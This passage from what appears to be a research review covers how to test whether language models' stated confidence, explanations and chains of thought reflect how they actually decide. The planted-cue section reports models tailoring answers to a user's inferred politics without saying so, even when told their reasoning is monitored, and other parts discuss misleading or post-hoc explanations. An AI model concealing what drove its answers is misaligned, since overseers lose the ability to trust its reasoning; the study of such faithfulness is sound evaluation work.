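The probe and the stated probabilities ranked forecasts equally well, so the probe's advantage was one that recalibration can often provide. The comparison favored the probe, because it had learned from past outcomes and the stated probabilities had not been corrected. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the researchers corrected the stated confidence of a model trained to report it well. The ECE was then 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

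In other cases the probe did add information. For GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers hadn't trained for forecasting, the probe's AUROC was 0.78, while that of the stated probabilities was 0.69. The advantage remained when they excluded forecasts in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. In the mathematics test, the probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

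A probe trained to predict correctness uses the model's activations to estimate its chance of success. This estimate should not be treated as the model's own belief, because the probe may pick up signs of a hard question that never affect how certain the model is. Ashuach and colleagues found that one model's hidden states can predict another model's errors, which also suggests that a probe may detect a question's difficulty rather than the model's own certainty.

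The forecasting study also shows a problem with using agreement between answers to measure belief. How much a model's answers vary depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its word choice. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.6, the share of forecasts that matched the model's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Judged by agreement, the model had become far less sure, yet its accuracy stayed at about 37% and its stated confidence at about 50%. Researchers should therefore report the temperature with any faithfulness score based on repeated answers.

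### Whether faithful wording is worth having

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time without hedging still scores 1 for faithfulness. Eikema and colleagues point out that fine-tuning like theirs can't correct this, because it only teaches the model to put into words the uncertainty it already has.

In their position paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is still a worthwhile target, partly because a model that tries to avoid errors by declining to answer will also withhold many correct answers. It can't distinguish its correct answers from its errors well enough to withhold only the errors. In their simulation, a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. If it hedged instead, users would still receive those answers, with a warning.

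Their other reason is that a model in principle has everything it needs to report its own confidence. The fine-tuning results support this for short factual questions. The argument is weaker for long reasoning, because the three estimates that Gani and colleagues compared don't indicate a single internal confidence that the model could report.

It is also unclear which confidence a model should be faithful to. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that training a base model to be an assistant makes it more overconfident and tends to concentrate its answers on one option. If that training removes most of the variation, a model may give the same answer 20 times and sound certain each time. It would then be faithful to a certainty that its original knowledge doesn't justify. The position paper therefore calls for training methods that preserve the uncertainty signal the model had before this training.

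One objection to hedging is that users prefer confident answers. The position paper replies that hedges needn't be intrusive, since a model can flag a single date or line of code. Another objection is that better probes might find a signal of truth inside the model, which would make hedging less necessary. The paper supports that search but doubts that such a signal exists for every obscure fact.

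How much a faithful hedge helps a user depends on how well the model's intrinsic confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. If answers that the model repeats consistently are right 90% of the time and its unstable answers 40% of the time, she can use faithful wording to decide which answers to check. The wording doesn't help her choose if both groups are right 60% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the AUROC of intrinsic confidence as a predictor of correctness alongside any faithfulness score.

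A model may also learn to imitate faithful hedging. For example, it might hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, and it would often score well because models tend to be unsure about rare names. Evaluators can test for this by collecting questions about obscure people that the model answers the same way every time. If it still hedges on those, its hedging depends on the name rather than on its confidence.

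## Testing whether an explanation reflects how the system decides

Suppose a language model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. Nobody has a record of the true reason, so an evaluator can't check the explanation against it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that all existing measures of faithfulness are therefore proxies. Most involve changing something, such as the patient's age, and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. The assumptions the evaluator has to make depend on what she changes.

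### Removing what the explanation names

The simplest explanations highlight the words in the input that mattered most. An evaluator can delete those words, or keep nothing else, and see what happens to the answer. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives its original answer to the full input x, and r is the highlighted text, then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

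Suppose the model gives a 0.90 probability of heart disease, and the explanation highlights "chest pain" and "flat ST segment", a feature of the heart tracing. If the probability falls to 0.40 without those words, comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.50. If the probability is 0.80 with only those words as input, sufficiency is 0.10. High comprehensiveness suggests that the prediction depended on the words, and a sufficiency near zero suggests that they were enough on their own to produce it.

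An explanation that highlighted the whole description would do well on both scores, so evaluators should compare explanations of similar length.

Both scores rely on the model treating the cut-down text like an ordinary patient description. But text with missing words is unnatural, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a remedy that perturbs the model's internal representation of the words instead of deleting them. A simpler check is to delete the same number of words at random and see whether the probability falls as far.

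Redundant evidence causes a different error. If either the chest pain or the heart tracing alone would have been enough for the model to make the same prediction, deleting one of them barely changes its output, so comprehensiveness is low even for a feature the model used.

### Editing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An evaluator can cut this text short, insert a mistake or replace it with a row of dots, then let the model continue from it. If the answer stays the same, the evaluator counts the reasoning as unfaithful, since the model apparently didn't need it. Paraphrasing the reasoning, by contrast, should leave the answer unchanged. *CASE* (2026) also uses a test that keeps the reasoning but swaps the question. If the answer changes, the model is probably taking it directly from the question.

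All of these tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which isn't quite the same as whether the text describes what caused the answer. A model that can multiply 7 by 8 without writing out any steps will answer 56 however the evaluator alters its written steps, even if those steps accurately describe the calculation. Reasoning about easy questions will therefore tend to look unfaithful.

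Some evidence suggests that the tests detect a real difference when conditions are simple enough. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models on a synthetic task with one intermediate step, with varying amounts of noise in the training data. With little noise, the models' steps were consistent and editing them changed the answers. Once the noise in the reasoning steps passed a threshold, the steps stopped being consistent and edits barely affected the answers. Both measures of faithfulness fell together, but the models were tiny and had only one step to check.

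### Planting a cue

An evaluator can supply the reason for a model's answer instead of searching for it. She adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", and looks for cases where the model switches to B. In those cases the hint caused the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) cites an early experiment of this kind, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 did not mention biases planted in the examples in their prompts.

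How often a model reports following a cue depends on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions where the cue was the user's outlook. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicated that the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as it might when an agent reads someone's email. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as messages and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

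The researchers required more than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated how often a model followed the cue without saying so:

unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning admits it)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and the cue's influence is stated in the reasoning for 30 of those 50, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

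All 15 models admitted to tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the same gap in unverbalized adoption, where a model follows a cue without mentioning it, by at most 0.07. Agents get much of their information from tools, so a test that plants cues only in the user's message will probably overstate how often an agent mentions in its reasoning what influenced it.

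The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. A second language model, acting as judge, found more admissions than the first judge for every model tested, though the two ranked the models similarly. The answers also followed the cue only about half the time (43% to 58%, depending on the condition). Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so picking a side at random would also match the cue half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had taken no firm position without a cue, but the cue may still have had no effect on some of the answers that matched it.

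Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a planted-cue test passed other faithfulness tests. Models also mentioned the cue more often when they were allowed more computation to answer, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

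Planted-cue tests also produce fewer usable cases as models improve. If a strong model follows a misleading hint on only three of 500 questions, the evaluator has three explanations to grade. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and note that Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. Preference cues may remain useful for longer than misleading hints, because adapting to a user's outlook isn't necessarily a mistake that a better model will stop making.

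### Changing the input and checking for a mention

Counterfactual tests change the input in ordinary ways instead of adding a misleading hint. In a common version, the evaluator inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention the inserted word.

Checking only the cases where the answer changed has a loophole, since a model that repeated the whole question in every explanation would always pass. Siegel and colleagues closed it in 2025 with a measure that *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes as the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For example:

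| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 12 | 8 |
| Word didn't change the answer | 16 | 64 |

The explanations mentioned 60% of the words that mattered and 20% of those that didn't, which gives a correlation of 0.36. If they had mentioned both kinds of word at the same rate, the correlation would be zero.

The measure still gives credit for naming a factor, even if the explanation is wrong about how that factor affected the answer. The inserted words can also produce sentences nobody would write, which brings back the problem of unnatural inputs.

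### Predicting what the model will do next

If the model really did rely on the patient's age, someone who knows this should be better at predicting its answer for a similar patient of a different age. This is the idea of counterfactual simulatability. Mayne and colleagues turned it into a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test, called the reference model, answers a question and explains its answer.
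2. The evaluator finds a similar question, the counterfactual.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original question, the reference model's answer and the counterfactual. It predicts how the reference model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The reference model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Over many questions, this gives the predictor's accuracy without explanations (A₀) and with them (A₁). NSG is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

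NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. Over 100 questions, the predictor's errors drop from 30 to 21. That drop is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected nine errors and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused six.

Dividing by 1 − A₀ allows comparison between models that are easy to predict and models that are hard to predict, but it also makes the result unstable when A₀ is high. If the predictor is already right 95% of the time, one more percentage point of accuracy raises NSG by 0.20.

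The choice of counterfactuals matters just as much, because a counterfactual too far from the original question tests something else. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking next whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mainly tests the predictor's knowledge of the weight the reference model assigns to a dollar bill. Artificial edits can also create implausible cases. When the researchers applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

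They therefore took their counterfactuals from real data. They used seven datasets, including records of heart disease, diabetes, employees who left their jobs and incomes in the 1994 US census, as well as a set of traffic dilemmas. They turned each entry into a short description with a yes-or-no question. Its counterfactual was another entry from the same dataset that differed from it in at most two features. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total.

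The researchers tested 18 reference models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations improved accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). NSG varied even more by subject, from 6% for the traffic dilemmas to 43% for diabetes, and some models' explanations gave no measurable help on some datasets.

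Part of the remaining shortfall comes from randomness in the reference models, which can't be predicted perfectly if they answer the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the 36% measured, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35%. Randomness therefore explains only a minority of the shortfall. Other causes include unfaithful explanations, incomplete explanations and mistakes by the predictors.

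### Whether the gain comes from self-knowledge

A plausible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model, which had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, and only predictors from outside both families.

| Reference models | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
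|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had an advantage too.

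The advantage is real but small. Explanations by outsiders produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so any capable model would have told the predictors most of what they learned about the case. An NSG of 35% is good evidence that an explanation helps prediction, but much weaker evidence that the model produced it through introspection.

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead in individual cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to a wrong prediction, as in the traffic dilemma where GPT-5.2 cited a principle and then broke it. The share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since all five predictors can be wrong about an unpredictable answer even when the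 explanation is sound.

In the income questions, models gave misleading explanations more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they weigh the most relevant factors, and are not hiding social bias. But the questions gave the models no reason to conceal anything, so the results may not apply to models that have such a reason.

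Mayne and colleagues also found, in initial experiments, that explanations helped more when the model stated higher confidence in its answer, but this could be only because confident answers are more stable. The method is hard to apply to a coding agent because it requires a clear rule for when two outputs count as the same. The researchers consider extending it from yes-or-no questions to free text an open problem.

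### When the metrics disagree

Different tests can produce opposite results on basic questions, such as whether larger models give more faithful explanations. In the NSG study, faithfulness rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* reports that smaller models often give more faithful explanations than larger ones. Nobody can check which metric was right without knowing the models' true reasoning.

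The choice of metric also has practical effects. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' own explanations by two faithfulness metrics and used the top-ranked ones as worked examples in prompts. The two metrics often selected different explanations. The average gain from selecting by faithfulness was small, and accuracy could rise or fall depending on the metric, the task and the model.

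Sun trained models to do better on one metric and then scored them on others. Models that improved on one test that edits the written reasoning didn't consistently improve on other tests of the same type. If all the metrics measured a single property, training on one should have helped with the rest. Sun recommends using several metrics together and not treating them as interchangeable.

### Testing the tests on known reasoning

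A more direct approach is to test a metric on cases where the evaluator already knows the reason for the model's answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by changing the facts that models rely on. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy, and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5.

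The researchers tested seven metrics on two models and four tasks, and none consistently beat chance. The table shows the diagnosticity of five metrics for written reasoning on the fact-checking task. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

| Metric | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
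| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 |

The metric that was best for Qwen was worst for Gemma, where it scored the false explanation higher in most pairs. Paraphrasing was the most reliable overall, but it beat chance significantly in only five of eight comparisons. No metric did so on questions that required several steps of reasoning. *CASE* cites Zaman and Srivastava's research as showing that two metrics, cutting the reasoning short and replacing it with dots, are among the most reliable. In the February 2025 version of their study, that holds for Qwen on fact-checking but not for Gemma.

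Two other metrics look far worse than they probably are. The word-insertion test scored 0.000 on every task, and a simple version of simulatability never exceeded 0.08. Both give only coarse scores, so the faithful and unfaithful explanations usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. If ties counted half, as they do in AUROC, both metrics would score near 0.5, because they mostly fail to separate the two kinds of explanation rather than ranking the unfaithful ones higher. The simple version of simulatability also differs from NSG because its predictor is given the original question instead of a counterfactual.

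The researchers may not always have known how the models reasoned. In the main experiments, they tried to change a model's beliefs by putting a new fact in its prompt, which the model could ignore. They checked whether the model found the faithful explanation less surprising than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about analogies between capital cities, so the results from the analogy task are weak evidence about the metrics.

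Later work has looked for reasoning that is easier to verify. Sun describes *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), which constructs tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. Sun cautions that this known reasoning is specific to those tasks, so a metric's success or failure on them may not generalize.

An evaluator can run a small check of her explanation metric on her own system. She could add a rule to the prompt, such as "predict heart disease for every patient over 60", and confirm that the answers follow it when she changes only the patient's age. She would then use the metric to score two explanations, one citing age and the other cholesterol. If it doesn't score the first higher, she has little reason to trust it on ordinary questions. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a rule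 written in the prompt is probably easier to trace than one the model learned in training.

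## Testing the reasons a system gives for expecting success or failure

A system's reason for expecting failure contains two claims. For example, "I may fail because I lack the exact setting name" implies both that the missing name lowered the system's estimate of its chance of success and that the missing name makes failure more likely. Either claim can be true without the other, so each needs its own test. By contrast, if a model cites a patient's age as its reason for predicting heart disease, the explanation only has to be correct about what influenced the prediction.

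### Changing the factor and measuring both effects

In the qutebrowser example, the evaluator can supply the name of the Chromium setting, collect new estimates, and have the coding agent make new attempts. She then computes two differences:

effect on the estimate = mean estimate with the name − mean estimate without it

effect on success = success rate with the name − success rate without it

This illustrative test adapts the counterfactual methods used for other explanations, and the numbers are invented. Without the name, the mean estimate is 45% and the agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts.

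| Estimate with the name | Success rate with the name | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | The missing name explains both the low estimate and many of the failures |
| 80% | 32% | It explains the estimate but not the failures |
| 45% | 60% | It explains many of the failures but not the estimate |
| 45% | 32% | It explains neither |

The second row is the most dangerous for an engineer. She reads the reason, looks up the name, gives it to the agent, and sees the estimate rise to 80%. The agent's overconfidence has grown from 15 points to 48, and it will fail almost as often as before. In the third row, looking up the name doubled the success rate, but she might decide it was a waste of time because the estimate didn't change.

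Telling the agent the name also tells it that the fix needs a Chromium setting, which may be the more useful hint. To separate the two, the evaluator can mention the need for a setting in both conditions and give the name in only one. If the agent makes its estimate in one run and does the work in another, as in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, it needs the name in both runs. Each estimate should also come from a fresh run, so that the agent can't see its earlier estimate and adjust the new one to match.

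### How many attempts the test needs

Estimates are easy to collect. If their standard deviation between runs is 15 points, ten estimates per condition are enough to measure the rise from 45% to 80% with a margin of error of about 14 points.

Comparing success rates takes more data because each attempt either succeeds or fails. The evaluator needs about 40 attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. For two conditions, that makes 80 attempts, which could take 20 hours of agent time at up to 15 minutes each.

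Showing that a factor doesn't matter takes far more attempts. With 100 attempts per condition, a rise from 30% to 32% has a 95% interval from about −11 to +15 points, so the name could still be quite important. The evaluator should decide beforehand how small an effect she is willing to ignore. If that is 10 points and she observes a rise of 2, she needs about 260 attempts per condition to rule out an effect larger than 10 points.

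These steps test one reason on one task. To learn whether an agent's reasons are usually right, the evaluator can change the factor the agent named in each of many tasks, run a few attempts per task, and average the effects across tasks. She also needs to measure the effect of changing other plausible factors, because almost any help makes a task easier. If fixing the named factor raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and fixing another plausible factor raises it by 18, she learns little from the agent's reasons about where to help.

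Testing many reasons one at a time produces false alarms. Yang and colleagues made 4,848 comparisons to check whether training had changed a model's chance of solving individual problems, each with 32 attempts before training and 32 after. At the 5% level, chance alone could have produced up to about 240 apparent changes. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found 32 changes, and they caution that 32 attempts may be too few to reveal small ones.

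### When factors interact

Suppose the dark-mode patch requires knowing both the Chromium name and the first version of Qt (the toolkit underneath qutebrowser) that supports the setting. The agent succeeds 30% of the time with neither fact, 32% with the name alone, 31% with the version alone and 70% with both. Giving the agent only one fact at a time would suggest that neither matters. Mayne and colleagues criticize most earlier counterfactual tests for varying a single concept, which can't show whether an explanation captures how concepts combine.

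The remedy is to test combinations of the factors. Two factors with two values each give four conditions, and the evaluator can use every attempt to measure both factors' effects. But measuring the interaction, meaning how much the effect of the name depends on the version, takes about four times as many attempts as measuring one factor's average effect with the same precision. The number of conditions also doubles with each added two-valued factor. Israelsen and colleagues describe five interrelated factors of a robot's competence, which would give 32 combinations even if each factor could only be good or bad.

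The evaluator can test the factors the agent cites, first separately and then together. If only the combination helps, "I lack the name" was an incomplete reason, and "I lack the name and the version" would have been better. She should also collect the agent's estimates of success in all four conditions (neither, name only, version only, and both). An agent whose estimate jumps to 80% when it has only the name has overlooked its need for the version.

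### What the agents' own words can show

The coding agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues gave reasons that could be tested by changing the factors they cite, but the researchers used those reasons only as examples. The researchers don't attribute the qutebrowser patch's failure to the Chromium name. The reviewer that gave the patch an 82% chance of success listed its additions, including a check for Qt 6.6. The quoted part of its reason doesn't mention the Chromium name, so it is unclear whether the reviewer had checked the name or never considered it.

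Reasons for expecting success need testing too. In another example, an engineer wanted to fix an error in a login service. Before starting work, an agent put the chance of success at 72% because the issue was clear, the error message pointed to the problem, and "the fix follows existing patterns in the codebase." Later estimates were 78% partway through, 92% for the finished patch, and 85% from a reviewer looking for bugs, but the patch failed. The reasons could still be true, since clear issues may well be easier to fix on average. To find out, the evaluator would have to make the error message vaguer and see whether the estimate and the success rate both fall.

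The test takes much less work when the reason concerns a finished patch. The bug-hunting reviewer gave a failed patch a 25% chance of success because a function called `get_doc` would leave a new identifier out of the OpenLibrary website's response. The evaluator could correct `get_doc` and run the benchmark's tests again. Since the code stays the same from run to run, one run shows whether this fault was the only reason the patch failed, unless the tests behave randomly. She would then ask for several new reviews to see whether the estimate rises above 25%.

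### Explaining uncertainty by conflicts in the evidence

Fact-checking is a simpler case, because the source of a system's uncertainty is often visible. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) present CLUE, a method that explains a model's uncertainty by pointing to places where the evidence agrees or conflicts. They say it is, to their knowledge, the first method to produce written explanations of this kind.

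The model receives a claim and two passages of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE then works in three steps:

1. It measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the three verdicts, u = −Σ P(y) ln P(y). Probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% give an entropy of 0.94, and 95%, 3% and 2% give 0.23. The maximum is 1.10.
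2. It finds pairs of phrases, one from each of two texts, that the model connects strongly. It takes these from the model's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt and asks the original model for a verdict, followed by an explanation of how these agreements and conflicts affect its confidence.

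A second version also alters the model's attention weights while it writes, to focus it on the chosen phrases. The baseline prompts the model to explain its uncertainty by citing conflicting or supporting phrases, but doesn't supply any.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues adapted the correlation test that inserts random adjectives and adverbs into the input. Their score is the correlation between each inserted word's effect on the entropy, rather than on the answer, and whether the explanation mentioned that word.

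The researchers used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters and 600 cases from each of two datasets, one about health claims and one closer to everyday fact-checking.

| Method | Faithfulness score, lowest to highest of six settings |
|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | −0.130 to −0.028 |
| CLUE | 0.005 to 0.089 |
| CLUE with altered attention | 0.020 to 0.102 |

With the baseline prompt, the explanations tended to mention the words that affected the entropy less. CLUE reversed this tendency in every setting, and four of the six scores for its second version were statistically significant at the 1% level. But the correlations are tiny. Even the highest, 0.102, means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much that word changed the entropy.

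Like the original test, the score ignores the direction of a word's effect, so an explanation can get credit for calling a word a source of doubt when the word made the model more certain. Random adjectives are also an indirect way to test an explanation about conflicting evidence. If the explanation cites a conflict between two passages over a drug's side effects, the evaluator could rewrite one passage to agree with the other and check whether the entropy falls.

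By other automatic measures, the explanations only loosely followed the phrases they were supposed to use. They covered at most 44% of the supplied pairs, and in that same setting, 53% of the pairs they mentioned had not been supplied.

In the human evaluation, 12 people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the baseline and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. These figures seem to combine the two versions, since they add up to about 100% with the baseline's. If so, a random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, and the result for overall quality would be about chance level. Sun and colleagues also report that both versions ranked above the baseline, but agreement between the raters was moderate to low. The version with altered attention scored higher on faithfulness,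 but the raters slightly preferred the other version.

CLUE addresses only the first claim in a reason, that the factor changed the system's uncertainty. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, and a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Another automatic score checks whether the explanation fits the model's verdict, which may be wrong. CLUE also covers only uncertainty caused by the evidence. Sun and colleagues note that it leaves out other sources, including gaps in the model's knowledge. The missing Chromium name is one such gap.

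There is some direct evidence about explanations of uncertainty, but not about explanations of competence. Neither CLUE's evaluation nor the coding-agent study changed a factor that a system had named and then measured both the system's estimate and its success.

### Reasons before or after the decision

Yang and colleagues trained models to solve problems or delegate them. The models normally wrote an analysis before each decision, but they did almost as well when asked to decide first. The table gives the main score, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the two choices equally.

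| Model and subject | Analysis first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The small losses in science could mean that writing the analysis helped a little. They could also come from the unfamiliar format, since training had always put the analysis first.

A language model writes from left to right, so an analysis that follows a decision can't have influenced it. The result therefore shows that these models could make most of their good decisions without the written analysis. An engineer who only needs the decision can stop the model there and save a median of 81 to 384 tokens, depending on the model and subject.

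If a system predicts its success equally well whether or not it writes an analysis before deciding, the reasons it gives could still be true. A person who instantly recognizes a hard problem can then correctly describe what made it look hard. The analysis could also still affect the decision when it comes first, because a system can get the same score in both formats while making different decisions. If it is right on 80 of 100 problems in each, its decisions could differ on as many as 40. To measure the influence of the analysis, an evaluator could insert a sentence such as "I don't remember this formula" into it and see how often the decision changes.

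How the models were trained is a better reason to doubt their explanations. The most successful method rewarded them only for making the right decision, so the reward did not favor true reasons over false ones. Two of the alternative methods trained the models on example analyses written by a model that already knew the right decision. Such examples teach a model to justify a decision rather than report how it reached one.

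Another method trained models on decisions alone, without reasons. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, this scored 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 from the most successful method, so a model can evidently learn to judge its competence fairly well without learning to explain the judgement. However, the training also reduced Qwen3-8B's problem-solving accuracy by about a tenth. It did much worse on the smaller models, which lost most of their ability to solve the problems.

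### Whether models have privileged access to their own competence

A reason for expecting failure such as "I lack the exact setting name" sounds like it relies on what researchers call privileged access, meaning information about a system's own state that an outside observer can't get. The system may instead be inferring its chances as an outsider would, from how hard the task looks and how well similar systems usually do.

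In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) make some of the strongest claims against privileged access. They trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama could answer questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the facts.

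The near-tie is weak evidence because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as either model. If neither model beats that baseline, the comparison can't show which has better information.

In a second, more informative experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined past successes and failures of eight models. It predicted whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when trained on Llama3.1-8B's record alone. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. The combined training set was also about eight times as large, which may account for some of the gain. Still, other models' records wouldn't help if each model's errors were mostly unique to it.

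Such comparisons can still miss private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where two models differed and found a small advantage for a model's own hidden states on factual questions. The advantage emerged in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if the private signal came from the model trying to recall a fact.

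Yang and colleagues' trained models also made decisions that reflected more than the general difficulty of the problems. The researchers measured how often each Qwen model solved each of 722 programming problems in 32 attempts, and did the same for an unrelated model, OLMoE. They then correlated the Qwen model's decisions with each model's success rate while holding the other's constant. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.32 with the Qwen model's own success rate and only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's.

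This shows that the decisions were specific to the model, which is a weaker finding than privileged access. The Qwen models had learned from their own past results on mathematics or science problems, and an outside model trained on the same results might have learned the same pattern. Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule this out, because it used only OLMoE's own success rates and didn't test whether OLMoE could predict Qwen's.

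Evidence on other kinds of self-knowledge is mixed too. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own behavior predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, but the advantage often disappeared outside simple settings. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but it concerned decisions rather than chances of success.

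On this evidence, an evaluator should assume that most of the information behind a competence estimate is available to an outsider. The most likely exception is the recall of facts. The qutebrowser reason combines both kinds of information. Anyone can search the repository for the Chromium name, but whether the model can recall the name is a fact about the model. The evaluator can test recall by asking the model for the name 20 times, without the repository. If the model gives the right name 18 times, it didn't need the external reference that its reason suggested it did. If it gives several different names, the doubt was justified, and she can ask another model to predict the same lapse. A correct prediction would mean that the first model didn't need privileged access to give its reason.

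## Measuring what people understand and do after a self-report

An engineer can receive an accurate estimate with a true reason and still misunderstand what the agent can do. To check her understanding, an evaluator can ask how satisfied she is with the report, question her about the agent, have her predict which tasks it will complete, or observe which tasks she hands over. Satisfaction ratings are the easiest of these measures to collect, but they test understanding least directly.

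### Ratings of goodness and satisfaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between an explanation's goodness and users' satisfaction with it. Goodness covers qualities such as clarity and precision, which independent researchers can judge with a checklist before anyone uses the system. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system. They rate it after working with the system, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about, for example, whether the explanation has enough detail or seems complete.

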